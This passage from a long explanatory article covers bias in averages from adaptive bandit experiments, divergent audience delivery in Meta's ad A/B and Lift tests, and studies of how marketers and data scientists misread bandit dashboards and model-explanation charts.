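If A succeeds and B fails, A gets the third trial and ends with an average of 1 or 0.5, which is 0.75 in expectation. If A fails and B succeeds, A stays at 0. If both succeed, A either stays at 1 or gets the third trial and averages 0.75 in expectation, so its expected average is 0.875. The arm that doesn't get the third trial stays at 1, so the higher average is 1. If both fail, the arm that gets the third trial ends at 0.5 or 0, and the other stays at 0.

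A's expected average is therefore 0.4375, although its true success rate is 0.5, and the same is true of B. If a coin toss had always decided the third trial, A's expected average would have been exactly 0.5. The difference arises because the system gives another trial to an arm that is ahead, which tends to pull its average down towards 0.5, but gives none to an arm that is behind, so its low average stays low. The system's overall success rate is unaffected, and the expected total is still 1.5 successes in three trials.

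The best-looking arm has the opposite problem. An operator who ends the experiment and keeps only that arm would expect it to succeed 69% of the time, but it would succeed only 50% of the time. Its average is exaggerated because the operator picks the winner after seeing the results. If a coin toss had always decided the third trial, the exaggeration would have been slightly larger, and the operator would have expected 75%.

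### When averages are too low and when they are too high

Statisticians call such results adaptively collected data, because earlier results influenced what the system tried next. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the shortfall in A's average is an example of a general rule. Their theorem has two conditions:

- If the system would choose an arm with a given average, it would also choose that arm with a higher average, other things being equal.
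- When the system passes over an arm, that arm's results don't affect which of the other arms it chooses.

Under these conditions, an arm's expected average at a time fixed in advance is never above its true mean. It equals the true mean only if the arm's own results don't affect how often the system shows it. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling meet the conditions, as does a common version of UCB ("upper confidence bound"), the family of algorithms that includes LinUCB. In simulations with five arms and 100 rounds, at least three of the five averages were too low in 59–74% of runs, depending on the algorithm.

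Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, called the earlier paper's title "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". The earlier paper's theorem applies to an arm and a time chosen in advance, but an operator often decides when to stop, and which arm to report, after seeing the results. Shin and colleagues proved that averages tend to be too low when results determine only which arm the system shows, and too high when results determine only when to stop or only which arm to report.

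The effect of stopping can be large. Suppose an offer sells on 10% of showings, and a marketer checks after every showing and stops at the first sale. The paper gives the expected average at that moment as μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), where μ is the true rate. In this example, it is about 26%.

For an arm chosen in advance, a single formula covers both directions:

expected average − true mean = −Cov(average, *n*) / E[*n*]

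where *n* is the number of times the system shows the arm. In the two-arm example, E[*n*] is 1.5 and the covariance is about 0.094, which gives −0.0625, the difference between 0.4375 and 0.5. A bandit shows an arm more when its average is high, so the covariance is positive and the average is too low. A marketer who stops at the first sale gets high averages from few showings, so the covariance is negative and the average is too high.

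When several of these effects operate at once, it is hard to predict whether they will push an average up or down overall. The direction is known for lil'UCB, an algorithm that looks for the best arm and uses results to decide what to show, when to stop and which arm to report. Shin and colleagues proved that the average of the arm it reports is always too high in expectation.

A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), adds a fourth source of bias called rewinding, which means going back to an earlier date because the figures looked good then. It also proves that the average converges on the true value as long as the number of showings behind it keeps growing, even if an analyst picks the arm and the date afterwards. An operator should therefore check the number of showings behind each average. In a contextual bandit, though, the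 average converges on the arm's value for the users who saw it, which for pack A was 20 cents rather than 11.

### How large the bias is

The bias is worst in short runs. Nie and colleagues simulated two arms whose rewards had a standard deviation of 1, and after 16 rounds the bias was between −0.25 and −0.32. Epsilon-greedy had almost no bias in long runs, because it keeps returning to every arm. An algorithm that never explored still had a bias of about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds. A new offer, or one offer within a small group of players, may have been shown only a few dozen times, even though operators may think of their data as plentiful.

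In August 2026, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out the size of the bias in long runs for a class of index algorithms, which choose the arm with the highest score, as LinUCB does, but without using context. The best-known is UCB1, whose score for an arm in round *t* is

x̄ + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where x̄ is the arm's average so far. The size of the bias depends on how the arm compares with the others:

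- **A single best arm** has a negligible bias.
- **A clearly worse arm** has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Ordinary sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the main problem with such an arm is that it has few showings.
- **Arms tied for best** have the most persistent bias. The algorithm keeps switching between them in response to luck, and the ratio of bias to sampling error falls only in proportion to 1/√(ln *T*), where *T* is the total number of rounds.

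Suppose three offers are tied for best, and one of them exactly meets a target. If an operator tests after 1,000 rounds whether that offer falls short of the target, a one-sided test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 6.8% of the time. After 10,000 rounds, it would still give one about 6.6% of the time. In a two-sided test, the errors in the two directions largely cancel.

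An operator can probably accept a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. Exact ties are rare, although Wang and colleagues expect the same bias when arms are nearly tied, as two near-duplicate packs might be. Their results do not yet cover Thompson sampling or contextual bandits. For an established offer with thousands of showings, the difference in audience is probably a much bigger problem than this bias.

### What corrections cost

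The easiest correction to explain is to use only the showings that the system chose at random. Under epsilon-greedy exploration with five arms and a random choice on 10% of visits, 100,000 visits give each arm about 2,000 random showings. These showings remove both distortions because they go to a representative sample of players and earlier results don't affect how many each arm gets. However, the operator has to ignore the other 90% of the data, which leaves a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way for an offer that one player in ten buys. The software also has to log which choices were random. Even with this correction, the arm with the highest average tends to look better than it is, so the operator needs fresh data to estimate its value.

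Nie and colleagues tested other corrections in simulations of 8 to 40 rounds. One correction shows the chosen arm twice each time, using one result to guide the bandit and the other to estimate the average. This removes the bias but discards half the data, and the mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, was 1–35% higher than for plain averages.

Their own method calculates how likely the bandit was to make the choices it made and adjusts the estimates accordingly. It removed at least 82% of the bias and had a lower mean squared error than plain averages in every case. However, an engineer must know the exact selection rule and add random noise to the bandit's choices, which reduces the reward somewhat. Neither method can correct the bias in an existing log.

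Propensity weighting can correct the bias in a bandit's averages if the log includes propensities, but its mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times as high as that of plain averages. Wang and colleagues suggest a small adjustment to one-sided tests for index algorithms such as UCB1. It requires no extra data, but the operator has to know how variable the rewards are and how many arms are tied for best.

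A bandit that explores more produces less biased averages but collects less reward. In the UCB family, the ratio of bias to sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of regret, which is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Halving that ratio therefore means roughly four times as much regret. That is a lot of reward to lose for cleaner averages, and a small random sample seems a better choice for most operators.

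### Running the same bandit twice

The bandit's overall average reward avoids the problems of comparing arms, but it also depends on luck. Early results influence what the bandit shows next, so two runs on the same population can go differently. A holdout shows how one run compared with the default, but a second launch in another country may do better or worse even if the players there are no different.

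Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, simulated 20,000 runs of a three-armed bandit and found that the usual formula for a confidence interval can be seriously wrong. The formula assumes independent results, but each of a bandit's choices depends on earlier ones. They instead estimate each arm's rewards from the log, use these estimates to build a simulator, and run the bandit in it many times. Their confidence interval also allows for error in the estimates. In their experiments, these intervals were reliable in settings where standard ones were often too narrow. The method requires enough exploration in the log and a copy of the bandit that engineers can run offline. The version they tested does not use context.

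Designers can also make a bandit less sensitive to luck. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that decides when to prompt people to brush their teeth. The app makes only 140 decisions per person, so the designers trained one model on everyone's data. They also replaced the usual all-or-nothing comparison in Thompson sampling with a smoother function to make the results easier to replicate.

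### Charts that seem to show individual preferences

Some charts seem to show that a bandit has learned what a particular person prefers. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, studied such charts from HeartSteps, a trial of an app that encouraged people with high blood pressure to be more active. Each of the 91 users had a separate bandit, which used a version of Thompson sampling to decide five times a day whether to send a suggestion, such as taking a walk. The reward was based on how many steps the user took in the next 30 minutes. The researchers analysed 90 days of data.

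A chart for each user showed the bandit's forecast of how much better it was to send a suggestion than not to. One user's forecasts stayed above zero after the first few days, as if the bandit had learned that suggestions always helped. Another user's forecasts were mostly positive when recent step counts had been steady and mostly negative when they had varied a lot. The forecast on day 40 uses nearly the same data as the forecast on day 39, so 90 days of consistent forecasts are weaker evidence than 90 separate confirmations, and a lucky start can affect the chart for weeks.

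Ghosh and colleagues tested whether chance could produce such charts:

1. They gave each chart a score. For a general preference, the score was the share of forecasts above zero. For a context field, it was the share of times when the forecast was higher with one value of the field than with the other. A chart counted as striking if its score was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.
2. They fitted a reward model to each user's data and then removed the effect in question. To test the general preference, for example, they made suggestions have no effect on steps at all. They kept the user's real contexts and the random variation in their steps.
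3. They ran the bandit from the start on these simulated users 500 times, with new random choices each time.
4. They compared the real charts with the simulated ones. If striking charts were just as common without the effect, the real charts were not good evidence that the bandit had learned anything.

They left out users with too little usable data for each comparison. The results were:

| Pattern in the chart | Users with the pattern | Simulated trials without the effect | Could chance explain it? |
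|---|---|---|---|
| Sending nearly always looks better, or nearly always worse | 18 of 63 | About 20% had a more extreme count | Yes |
| Sending nearly always looks better | 17 of 63 | None had as many | Unlikely |
| Forecast depends on how variable recent steps were | 39 of 60 | None had as many | Unlikely |
| Forecast depends on being at home or work | 7 of 12 | None had as many | Unlikely |
| Forecast depends on recent use of the app | 4 of 43 | Typically had more | Yes |

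The top two rows differ because the simulated bandits often produced charts that stayed below zero by chance, but rarely ones that stayed above it. Only one real user had a chart that stayed below zero. When the researchers looked at the 18 users individually, they found that chance was unlikely to produce the charts of 13 users but could easily have produced those of the other five. When designing the bandit, the team had expected recent app use to matter, and the charts seemed to partly support this until they ran the test.

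The test assumes that the fitted reward model is correct and that users' responses don't change over time. It doesn't work for algorithms that choose without randomness, such as LinUCB. The paper describes the test as exploratory.

Passing the test also doesn't show that personalisation was worthwhile. If sending a suggestion nearly always looked better for 17 users, a rule that always sent one might have served them just as well. The scores for context fields are based on how often the forecast was higher, even if sending was the better choice either way, so a field can pass without ever changing what the bandit should do.

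This test requires an engineer who can rerun the bandit on simulated users. An easier check is to give the bandit a meaningless context field, such as a random label of 0 or 1 for each player. If players labelled 1 appear to prefer the $5 pack on the dashboard, the marketer knows that chance alone can produce a preference of that size, and should be sceptical of similar patterns for country or time of day.

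## What do A/B tests on advertising platforms measure?

When a company advertises on Facebook or Google, the platform chooses who sees each ad, using data and models that it doesn't disclose, and reports results for groups no finer than age or gender. The company's marketers can't ask an engineer for the log or the propensities, or to have some ads chosen at random, as they could if the company ran its own bandit.

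The platforms offer A/B tests that assign each user to one of the ads at random. The assignment only determines which ad a user is eligible to see, and the platform's targeting algorithm still decides whether the user sees it. The ads can therefore still reach different kinds of users, just as packs A and B went to different players.

### How the auction selects an audience

Whenever a user is due to see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describe the company's auction in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. The ad with the highest total value wins. Total value combines the advertiser's bid with the ad's relevance, which includes the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as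 click or buy.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper who designs gardens with native plants that need little water. The landscaper wants to know whether to promote them as attractive or as sustainable, and tests one ad of each kind. Suppose, for simplicity, that the auction values each ad at its bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a response. Suppose also that the landscaper bids $10 per enquiry and the best rival ad is worth 15 cents (both figures are invented).

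| User's interest | Aesthetics ad | Sustainability ad |
|---|---|---|
| Home decor | 2% × $10 = 20 cents, wins | 1% × $10 = 10 cents, loses |
| Outdoor activities | 1% × $10 = 10 cents, loses | 2% × $10 = 20 cents, wins |

Half the users in each row are eligible for each ad, but only decor enthusiasts see the aesthetics ad and only outdoor enthusiasts see the sustainability ad. Real audiences overlap much more. Researchers call it divergent delivery when the mix of people who see one ad differs from the mix who see the other.

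Meta's A/B tests work as follows, according to Burtch and colleagues:

1. Meta's software combines each user's ID with a random number for the test, and uses the result to assign the user to one ad.
2. The auctions run as usual. If ad A wins an auction for a user assigned to ad B, the software withholds ad A and shows the next best ad.
3. The software counts how often it showed each ad and how many conversions, such as purchases, it can attribute to those showings. Users who never saw their assigned ad drop out of the comparison.
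4. It simulates the results many times to allow for chance, and names as the winner the ad that most often has the lower cost per conversion.

In Burtch and colleagues' example, ad A costs $250 and brings 20 conversions ($12.50 each), while ad B costs $180 and brings 30 ($6.00 each). B would win well over 90% of the simulations. This percentage accounts only for chance, not for differences between the two audiences, so it is not the probability that B is the better ad, although an advertiser could easily read it that way. A longer test would push the percentage closer to 100% without making the audiences any more alike.

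### How the better ad can lose

Suppose that keen gardeners respond to ad A 10% of the time and to ad B 8% of the time, while other people respond 3% and 2% of the time. Everyone prefers ad A. But keen gardeners make up only 20% of the people who see ad A, and 80% of the people who see ad B. The overall response rates are then:

- Ad A: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3% = 4.4%
- Ad B: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%

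If keen gardeners had made up half of both audiences, ad A would have won by 6.5% to 5.0%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The landscaper can't detect it, because the platform reports only the 4.4% and the 6.8% and doesn't identify the keen gardeners.

A smaller difference between the audiences can also reverse the result. If ad A's audience stays the same, ad B wins as soon as keen gardeners make up more than 40% of ad B's audience. Braun and Schwartz give a similar example in which the more responsive type makes up 42% of one audience and 74% of the other. A reversal is most likely when the ads are similar and the people vary widely. This is probably common, since marketers often test two versions of the same ad.

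Braun and Schwartz also simulated tests with two types of user. Divergent delivery distorted the comparison when one type was three times as responsive as the other, but not when both were equally responsive on average. An advertiser doesn't know which case applies, because the types are hidden.

Braun and Schwartz point out that in an ordinary campaign the algorithm could simply stop showing the weaker ad. In a test it has to keep showing both, and it gets the best results from the weaker one by showing it to the most responsive people. This explains ad B's audience better than ad A's, since ad A would also do best with keen gardeners. Braun and Schwartz suggest that the algorithm may give too much weight to small differences in content, and so separate the audiences more than people's preferences justify.

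Measuring how often live tests produce a reversal would require running the same test with and without divergent delivery, which advertisers can't switch off. An insider at a major platform recalled hearing that making this possible would take "two to three years of engineering work". The platform also has little reason to pay for that work, because divergent delivery usually brings more conversions.

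### The Detroit recruitment test

Braun and Schwartz became interested in the problem in the summer of 2018, when they ran a test with the City of Detroit to find out which messages would attract applicants for city jobs. The city planned to use the results in print and at job fairs as well as online. The audience was everyone aged 18 to 40 on Facebook and Instagram within 20 miles of Detroit City Hall, excluding Canada.

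They tested 14 ads. Twelve of them combined three jobs, two headlines (serve your community or advance your career) and two styles of text (rational or emotional). The other two promoted local non-profit organisations. In three weeks, Facebook showed the ads 533,161 times to 96,150 people, of whom 50.2% were women. The proportion of women varied between ads:

| Subject of the ads | Women among people reached | Women's share of showings |
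|---|---|---|
| Domestic violence officer | 52.2% | 58% |
| Data analyst | 49.7% | 55% |
| Patrol officer | 47.4% | 48% |
| Anti-truancy programme | 57.0% | 66% |
| Police Athletic League | 50.8% | 55% |

The gap between the domestic violence and patrol ads is far too large to be due to chance. It is about five percentage points if we count people, and ten if we count showings, because women who saw the domestic violence ads tended to see them more often. The emotional text reached slightly more women than the rational text (50.3% against 49.2%). Skewed delivery of job ads can also be discriminatory, which is a separate problem from measurement.

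Gender alone would barely have affected the comparison. If 2% of women and 1% of men responded to each ad, the response rate would be 1.52% in an audience with 52.2% women and 1.47% in one with 47.4% women. The researchers could also have corrected for gender by reweighting the results. The imbalance matters mainly because it indicates that the algorithm was choosing a different audience for each ad. It probably relied much more on information that Facebook doesn't report, such as people's interests and past behaviour.

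For the same reason, Braun and Schwartz argue that equal proportions of men and women would not have shown that the test was fair. The landscaper's two ads could both reach audiences that are half female and have the same average age, even if keen gardeners made up 20% of one audience and 80% of the other.

The Detroit test shows that divergent delivery happens during a formal test, which researchers had not documented before. It does not show that divergent delivery made the wrong ad win, because Braun and Schwartz report who saw the ads but not which ad attracted the most applicants.

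### What a Lift test can and cannot compare

The Detroit researchers used a version of what Meta calls a Lift test, which includes a holdout group that doesn't see the ad. Researchers used to show this group an unrelated charity ad, but the algorithm targets charity ads too. In Detroit, one non-profit ad's audience was 57.0% women and the other's was 50.8%, so the choice of ad would have changed the makeup of the control group.

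In a Lift test, users in both groups go through the same auctions. When the advertiser's ad wins an auction for a user in the holdout group, the software removes it just before display and shows the next best ad, so the algorithm treats both groups identically up to that point. Meta then compares all conversions in the two groups, including those of people who would never have been shown the ad. The difference is the lift, or the extra conversions the campaign caused.

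An ordinary A/B test can't measure lift, because it has no group without ads. Suppose 1% of the people who saw the landscaper's ad A would have got in touch anyway, compared with 6% of those who saw ad B. Ad A then caused 3.4 enquiries per 100 people and ad B only 0.8, although ad B won the A/B test by 6.8% to 4.4%. The algorithm may well produce such results, because showing ads to people who are already about to buy is a good way to record conversions. Sharma and colleagues found the same problem with clicks on Amazon's recommendations.

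A Lift test can also include several ads, each with its own holdout group, as in Detroit. Each ad's lift is then a fair estimate of its effect on the people it reached, but the difference between two lifts reflects both the ads and their different audiences. If nobody would have contacted the landscaper without seeing an ad, the two lifts would be 4.4 and 6.8 percentage points, and the worse ad would still have the larger lift. Meta's software picks a winner in such tests based on the cost of each extra conversion. An advertiser can use this result to choose between two campaigns, but not to learn which message people prefer.

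A lift estimate also doesn't apply to people the campaign didn't reach. Braun and Schwartz show that if the algorithm targets people who are likely to buy anyway, the same ad might have had more effect on people who didn't see it.

### How common divergent delivery is

Outsiders can compare audiences only by age and gender, but Burtch and colleagues had access to Meta's own records. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and the three who work there full-time own stock in the company. The team compared audiences on 14 ordinary characteristics, such as gender, number of friends and type of phone, and on the 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarise each user for ad targeting. These numbers capture most of the hidden information that worried Braun and Schwartz.

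The researchers measured imbalance in two ways. The first was the share of comparisons that were statistically significant at the 5% level, which should be about 5% if the groups differ only by chance. The second was the standardised mean difference, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.2 as meaningful. For gender, 0.2 corresponds to a gap of about ten percentage points, so the gap between Detroit's domestic violence and patrol ads would be about 0.1 if each person is counted once and 0.2 if every showing is counted.

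In 3,204 Lift tests, 5% of the comparisons between the test and holdout groups were significant, and 0.16% of the standardised differences exceeded 0.2. In 181,890 A/B tests, the figures were 25% and 22%.

The Lift result is good evidence that Meta's holdout groups work, which Braun and Schwartz did not dispute. Burtch and colleagues say that divergent delivery doesn't apply to Lift tests, but they compared each ad's test group only with its own holdout group. They did not compare the audiences of different ads in the same Lift test, which is where the imbalance in Detroit appeared.

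The A/B result confirms that divergent delivery is widespread, but the 22% partly reflects advertisers' own choices. Many tests deliberately gave the two campaigns different goals, budgets or target audiences. The researchers therefore selected 46,912 tests in which these settings and the bids were the same:

| Goal of both campaigns | Tests | Standardised differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 612 | 5% |
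| Conversions | 8,173 | 14% |
| Leads | 1,227 | 23% |
| Engagement | 20,865 | 28% |
| Traffic to a website | 16,035 | 29% |

Matching the settings does not ensure balance. For engagement and traffic, tests with matched settings were slightly less balanced than the larger set of tests that shared only a goal. Awareness campaigns have the least imbalance because they aim to reach as many people as possible, so the algorithm has less need to predict how each person will respond.

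### Can an advertiser prevent it?

Some researchers had already suggested that an advertiser could avoid divergent delivery by choosing reach as the goal. Braun and Schwartz called such claims "at best, conjecture", and noted that the audiences in the test behind this suggestion were unbalanced. Burtch and colleagues blame the imbalance on automatic placement, which let Meta's software decide where each ad appeared, for example on Facebook or Instagram.

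The researchers then looked for awareness tests in which each campaign used a single still image and hardly anyone saw an ad twice. Only three of the 181,890 tests qualified. These covered about 360,000 users in total, and no standardised difference exceeded 0.2. A search through two years of older data found 17 more such tests. About 3% of their standardised differences exceeded 0.2, but the share of significant comparisons matched what chance would produce. The researchers also examined a five-ad test that one of them had run with the same budget, schedule and audience for every ad, and with placement fixed to the Facebook news feed. They again found no sign of imbalance.

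These results contradict the claim that an advertiser can do nothing about divergent delivery, at least while Meta offers the necessary settings. But the researchers say that balance "can never be guaranteed", and there are only 21 such tests, all on one company's platforms. For 18 of them, the researchers had only a 1% sample of the showings, which makes small imbalances harder to detect.

It is also unclear how small an imbalance has to be before an advertiser can ignore it. The 0.2 threshold comes from a different field, as Burtch and colleagues acknowledge. In the landscaper's example, the ranking reverses at a standardised difference of about 0.45. If ad B were nearly as good as ad A, with response rates of 9.8% and 2.9%, a standardised difference of about 0.05 would reverse the ranking, although the landscaper would then lose very few responses by picking the wrong ad.

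For advertisers who see only age and gender, Burtch and colleagues suggest dividing each difference in age or gender between the audiences by its standard error. In the 612 awareness tests, hidden traits tended to be unbalanced when any ratio exceeded 1.5. The gender difference between Detroit's domestic violence and patrol ads has a ratio of more than 11. With one gender comparison and six age groups, perhaps half of all perfectly balanced tests will have at least one ratio above 1.5 by chance, so the check will produce many false alarms. A test that passes may also still have unbalanced hidden traits.

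An awareness test shows the ads to people whom a sales campaign would mostly skip, so it probably leads to fewer purchases. Its winner also may not be the best ad for the people a sales campaign would reach.

### Which decisions the tests support

Burtch and colleagues regard divergent delivery as a deliberate feature of A/B tests. A landscaper who keeps advertising on Facebook will get responses from the people Facebook selects for each ad. If ad B brings in more enquiries than ad A under those conditions, it doesn't matter much to the business whether the ad or the targeting caused the difference. The landscaper can't tell Facebook to show ad A to keen gardeners, because neither the landscaper nor Facebook has a list of them.

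Braun and Schwartz agree that advertisers should keep using A/B tests to choose an ad for the same platform with the same settings. They add that the algorithm must not change between the test and the campaign, but it might, because it keeps learning. Burtch and colleagues say that an A/B test can't show which ad causes more extra sales, so they overstate its value to advertisers who care about profit when they say it gives advertisers "precisely the information" they need.

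The two teams differ mainly over what an advertiser can learn about the ads themselves. If the landscaper puts ad B on a billboard because it won on Facebook, the same people will see the billboard whichever ad is on it, and all of them would have preferred ad A. Braun and Schwartz advise against using platform A/B tests for such decisions at all. Burtch and colleagues would accept a tightly configured test as one piece of evidence among several, and urge particular caution about applying the result to other platforms. The table below shows what each test can reasonably support.

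| Decision | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Which ad to run in the next campaign on the same platform, judged by recorded conversions | An ordinary A/B test with the campaign's own settings |
| Whether a campaign causes enough sales to pay for itself | A Lift test of that campaign |
| Which of two campaigns causes more sales per dollar on that platform | A Lift test of both, treating each ad and its audience as a package |
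| Which message to use on billboards, on television or for the whole brand | Neither test in its usual form, though a tightly configured A/B test may help |

Marketers do use these tests for the last kind of decision. The analytics team of a Fortune 500 company told Braun and Schwartz that it tests ideas for television ads online because proper experiments on television are difficult. David Hardisty, a marketing researcher quoted in UBC Sauder's *Facebook is constantly experimenting on consumers* (2025), warns that a very successful ad may just have reached a small group of people who love it. A company that redesigned its whole product line to match the ad could alienate most of its customers.

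Meta's instructions make this mistake easy. *Split Testing*, its guide for developers updated in March 2026, says that changing only one variable at a time "preserves the scientific integrity of your test" and helps to identify what drives better performance. This would be true if the same kinds of people saw both ads. The guide recommends a Lift test for measuring "true causal impact", but it doesn't mention that the audiences may differ when only the ad changes.

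Training in statistics doesn't seem to prevent this error. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used the platforms' testing tools. Most of the studies wrongly presented the tests as randomised experiments, and the practice had not become much rarer over time. To learn which message people prefer, a marketer could instead randomly assign visitors to messages somewhere the company controls who sees what, such as its own website. The result would apply only to the kinds of people who visit the site, but the same kinds of people would see both messages.

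## How well do non-experts read dashboards and explanations?

A company that runs its own bandit can show its marketers far more than an advertising platform does. Maher and colleagues found no published dashboard for contextual bandit operators, so they designed one. They assumed its readers could follow figures and charts but knew no statistics, and interviewed three marketers to see how well it worked.

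### A dashboard in three levels

The dashboard covers the bandit as a whole, then each arm, then the context fields. The table lists the main elements and how the three marketers coped with them.

| Element | What it shows | How the marketers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | Percentage uplift over the original offer, number of players, dollars spent per player | All understood them quickly |
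| Dollars spent | Predicted spending on each offer across all players, with a range | All understood the column |
| Expected benefit | The value gain of each offer | None could define it |
| Winner frequency | How often the bandit showed each offer | All understood it, with some prompting |
| Radar chart | A dot for each kind of player, in the segment of the offer predicted to suit them best, and further out the more that offer beats the original | Daunting at first, but all could use it to compare offers |
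| Bar chart | The value gain of each context field | Two used it and one did not |

Each interview lasted 45 minutes and began with a short explanation of contextual bandits. The interviewees were marketing professionals who would use such a dashboard at work and had much experience with A/B tests but little with bandits. The marketers explored the dashboard while explaining what they thought each part meant. The interviewers also asked them whether the bandit was doing well and whether they would change any offers or context fields.

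All three said that the bandit was beating the original offer and that they would have kept it running. They based both answers only on the uplift figure in the top left corner. But a few purchases can change this figure a lot if the bandit rarely shows the original offer.

None of the marketers could interpret the "expected benefit" column, which read +0.17 for the $0.99 offer, for example. They realised that the figure compared the offer with something, and guessed that it was the original offer. Then they noticed that the original had its own figure, which would have to be zero if they were right. Their reasoning was good, but even with extensive prompting none of them worked out that the figure compares the bandit with the same bandit without the offer in question. The original has a value because some players would spend less if the bandit could no longer show it to them.

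Maher and colleagues blame the label, which made sense to them as statisticians because they use "expected" to mean average. All the marketers, however, understood "uplift vs original". A label such as "revenue lost without this offer" might have helped, although the paper does not specify what players would see instead.

All three marketers picked the $2.99 and $9.99 offers as the best, using a mixture of the expected benefit, the winner frequency and the radar chart. These measures are not fully independent. If the reward model overestimates the $9.99 offer, the bandit will show it more often and the radar chart will put more players in its segment, so the winner frequency and the chart will both make the offer look good. The expected benefit, the one column the marketers didn't understand, could reveal the mistake if the software calculates it by inverse-propensity scoring, which uses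 actual purchases rather than predictions.

Two of the marketers used the bar chart to argue that removing weak context fields would improve the bandit. The third ignored the chart and relied on experience of how players behave in different countries. Even if that experience was accurate, it may not have shown whether those countries need different offers. The other two could also have been wrong, because overlapping fields such as country and language can each have a misleadingly short bar.

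### The range is not a margin of error

All three marketers asked whether the results were statistically significant, and two wanted to know how many observations each number was based on, but the dashboard showed neither. It did show a range beside each offer's predicted spending, which someone used to A/B tests could easily mistake for a margin of error. The software calculates this range by predicting how much each player would spend on the offer and taking the 10th and 90th percentiles of those predictions. The range therefore shows how much predicted spending varies between players, not how uncertain the average is.

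In the earlier example of packs A and B, half the players have paid before. Once the model has learned what each half spends on average, the dashboard will show 11 cents for pack A, with a range of 2 to 20, and 12 cents for pack B, with a range of 6 to 18. More data will not narrow either range. A marketer who mistakes these ranges for margins of error will see that they overlap and conclude that the packs are about equally good, when each pack is better for half the players.

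A new offer can cause the opposite mistake. If only a few dozen players have seen it, the model may not have learned which players like it and may predict similar spending for everyone. The range will then be narrow, and the offer the operator knows least about will look the most certain. Maher and colleagues say all three marketers understood this column, but they do not report whether anyone knew what the range meant.

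### Would the marketers have noticed a failing bandit?

Maher and colleagues conclude that carefully balancing rigour with accessible presentation can "empower non-experts to manage complex machine learning systems". The interviews give this some support. After a brief introduction, the marketers could read most of a fairly complicated page, and the information they asked for was what they most needed. The researchers also reported their own mistakes frankly, although all six work at Metica, the company that built the dashboard and already uses it commercially.

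Three interviews are enough to find a confusing label, but too few to estimate what share of marketers could manage a bandit algorithm with this dashboard. If only 37% of marketers could answer a question correctly, three chosen at random would all get it right about 5% of the time.

Every interviewee saw the same dashboard, which showed a bandit that was apparently doing well, so interviewing more people in the same way would not have shown whether the dashboard helps marketers judge a bandit. Someone who approved of every bandit would have given the same answers as someone who could tell good ones from bad ones. A better test would show some marketers a bandit that works and others a bandit whose uplift comes from a few lucky purchases. If nearly everyone in both groups kept the bandit running, the dashboard would not have helped them spot the problem, however comfortable they felt with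 it.

The researchers had worried that marketers would not trust figures from off-policy evaluation. Nobody objected, and the paper advises other designers not to avoid such methods. But none of the marketers could define the metric they accepted, so their acceptance could equally be a sign of overtrust. People sensibly rely on measurements they can't define, such as blood tests, because someone competent has checked the method, whereas the marketers had only the dashboard to rely on. They asked about statistical significance but were willing to keep the bandit running without an answer.

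### Data scientists and planted problems

Larger studies have tested whether people catch errors that researchers planted. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists, who know far more statistics than most marketers. Eleven of them received a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts that explained its predictions. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted incomes jump at that age.

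The data scientists noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers credited any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the data had three different labels for federal employees. Yet their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

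Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Overall, about two thirds gave ratings on the favourable side of the scale. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on charts of individual predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two types of chart.

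The ratings were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with a real launch. But the survey suggests that people may use a model despite doubting it, much as the marketers questioned significance without changing their decision. Experience helped somewhat, in that people who had used machine learning for longer gave lower ratings. Those who wanted more thorough tests tended to argue against using the model.

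Some participants saw charts of a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to plot one input at a time. Others saw charts from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a complex model's prediction among its inputs. Participants who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than those who saw the SHAP charts.

Even a correctly read chart can lead to a false conclusion, because it describes the model rather than the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business research that used SHAP or a similar method, LIME, and counts as misuse any claim about real outcomes that rests on these explanations of a model's predictions. A marketer would make the same error by concluding from a tall bar for "country" on the bandit dashboard that living in a certain country makes people spend more. The bar shows only that the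 bandit earns more when it can use that field.

### Transparent models and unusual cases

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total to test whether a simpler model would solve these problems. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see its formula and others only its prediction. In the first three experiments, the model also had either two inputs or eight. All participants saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from the presentation.

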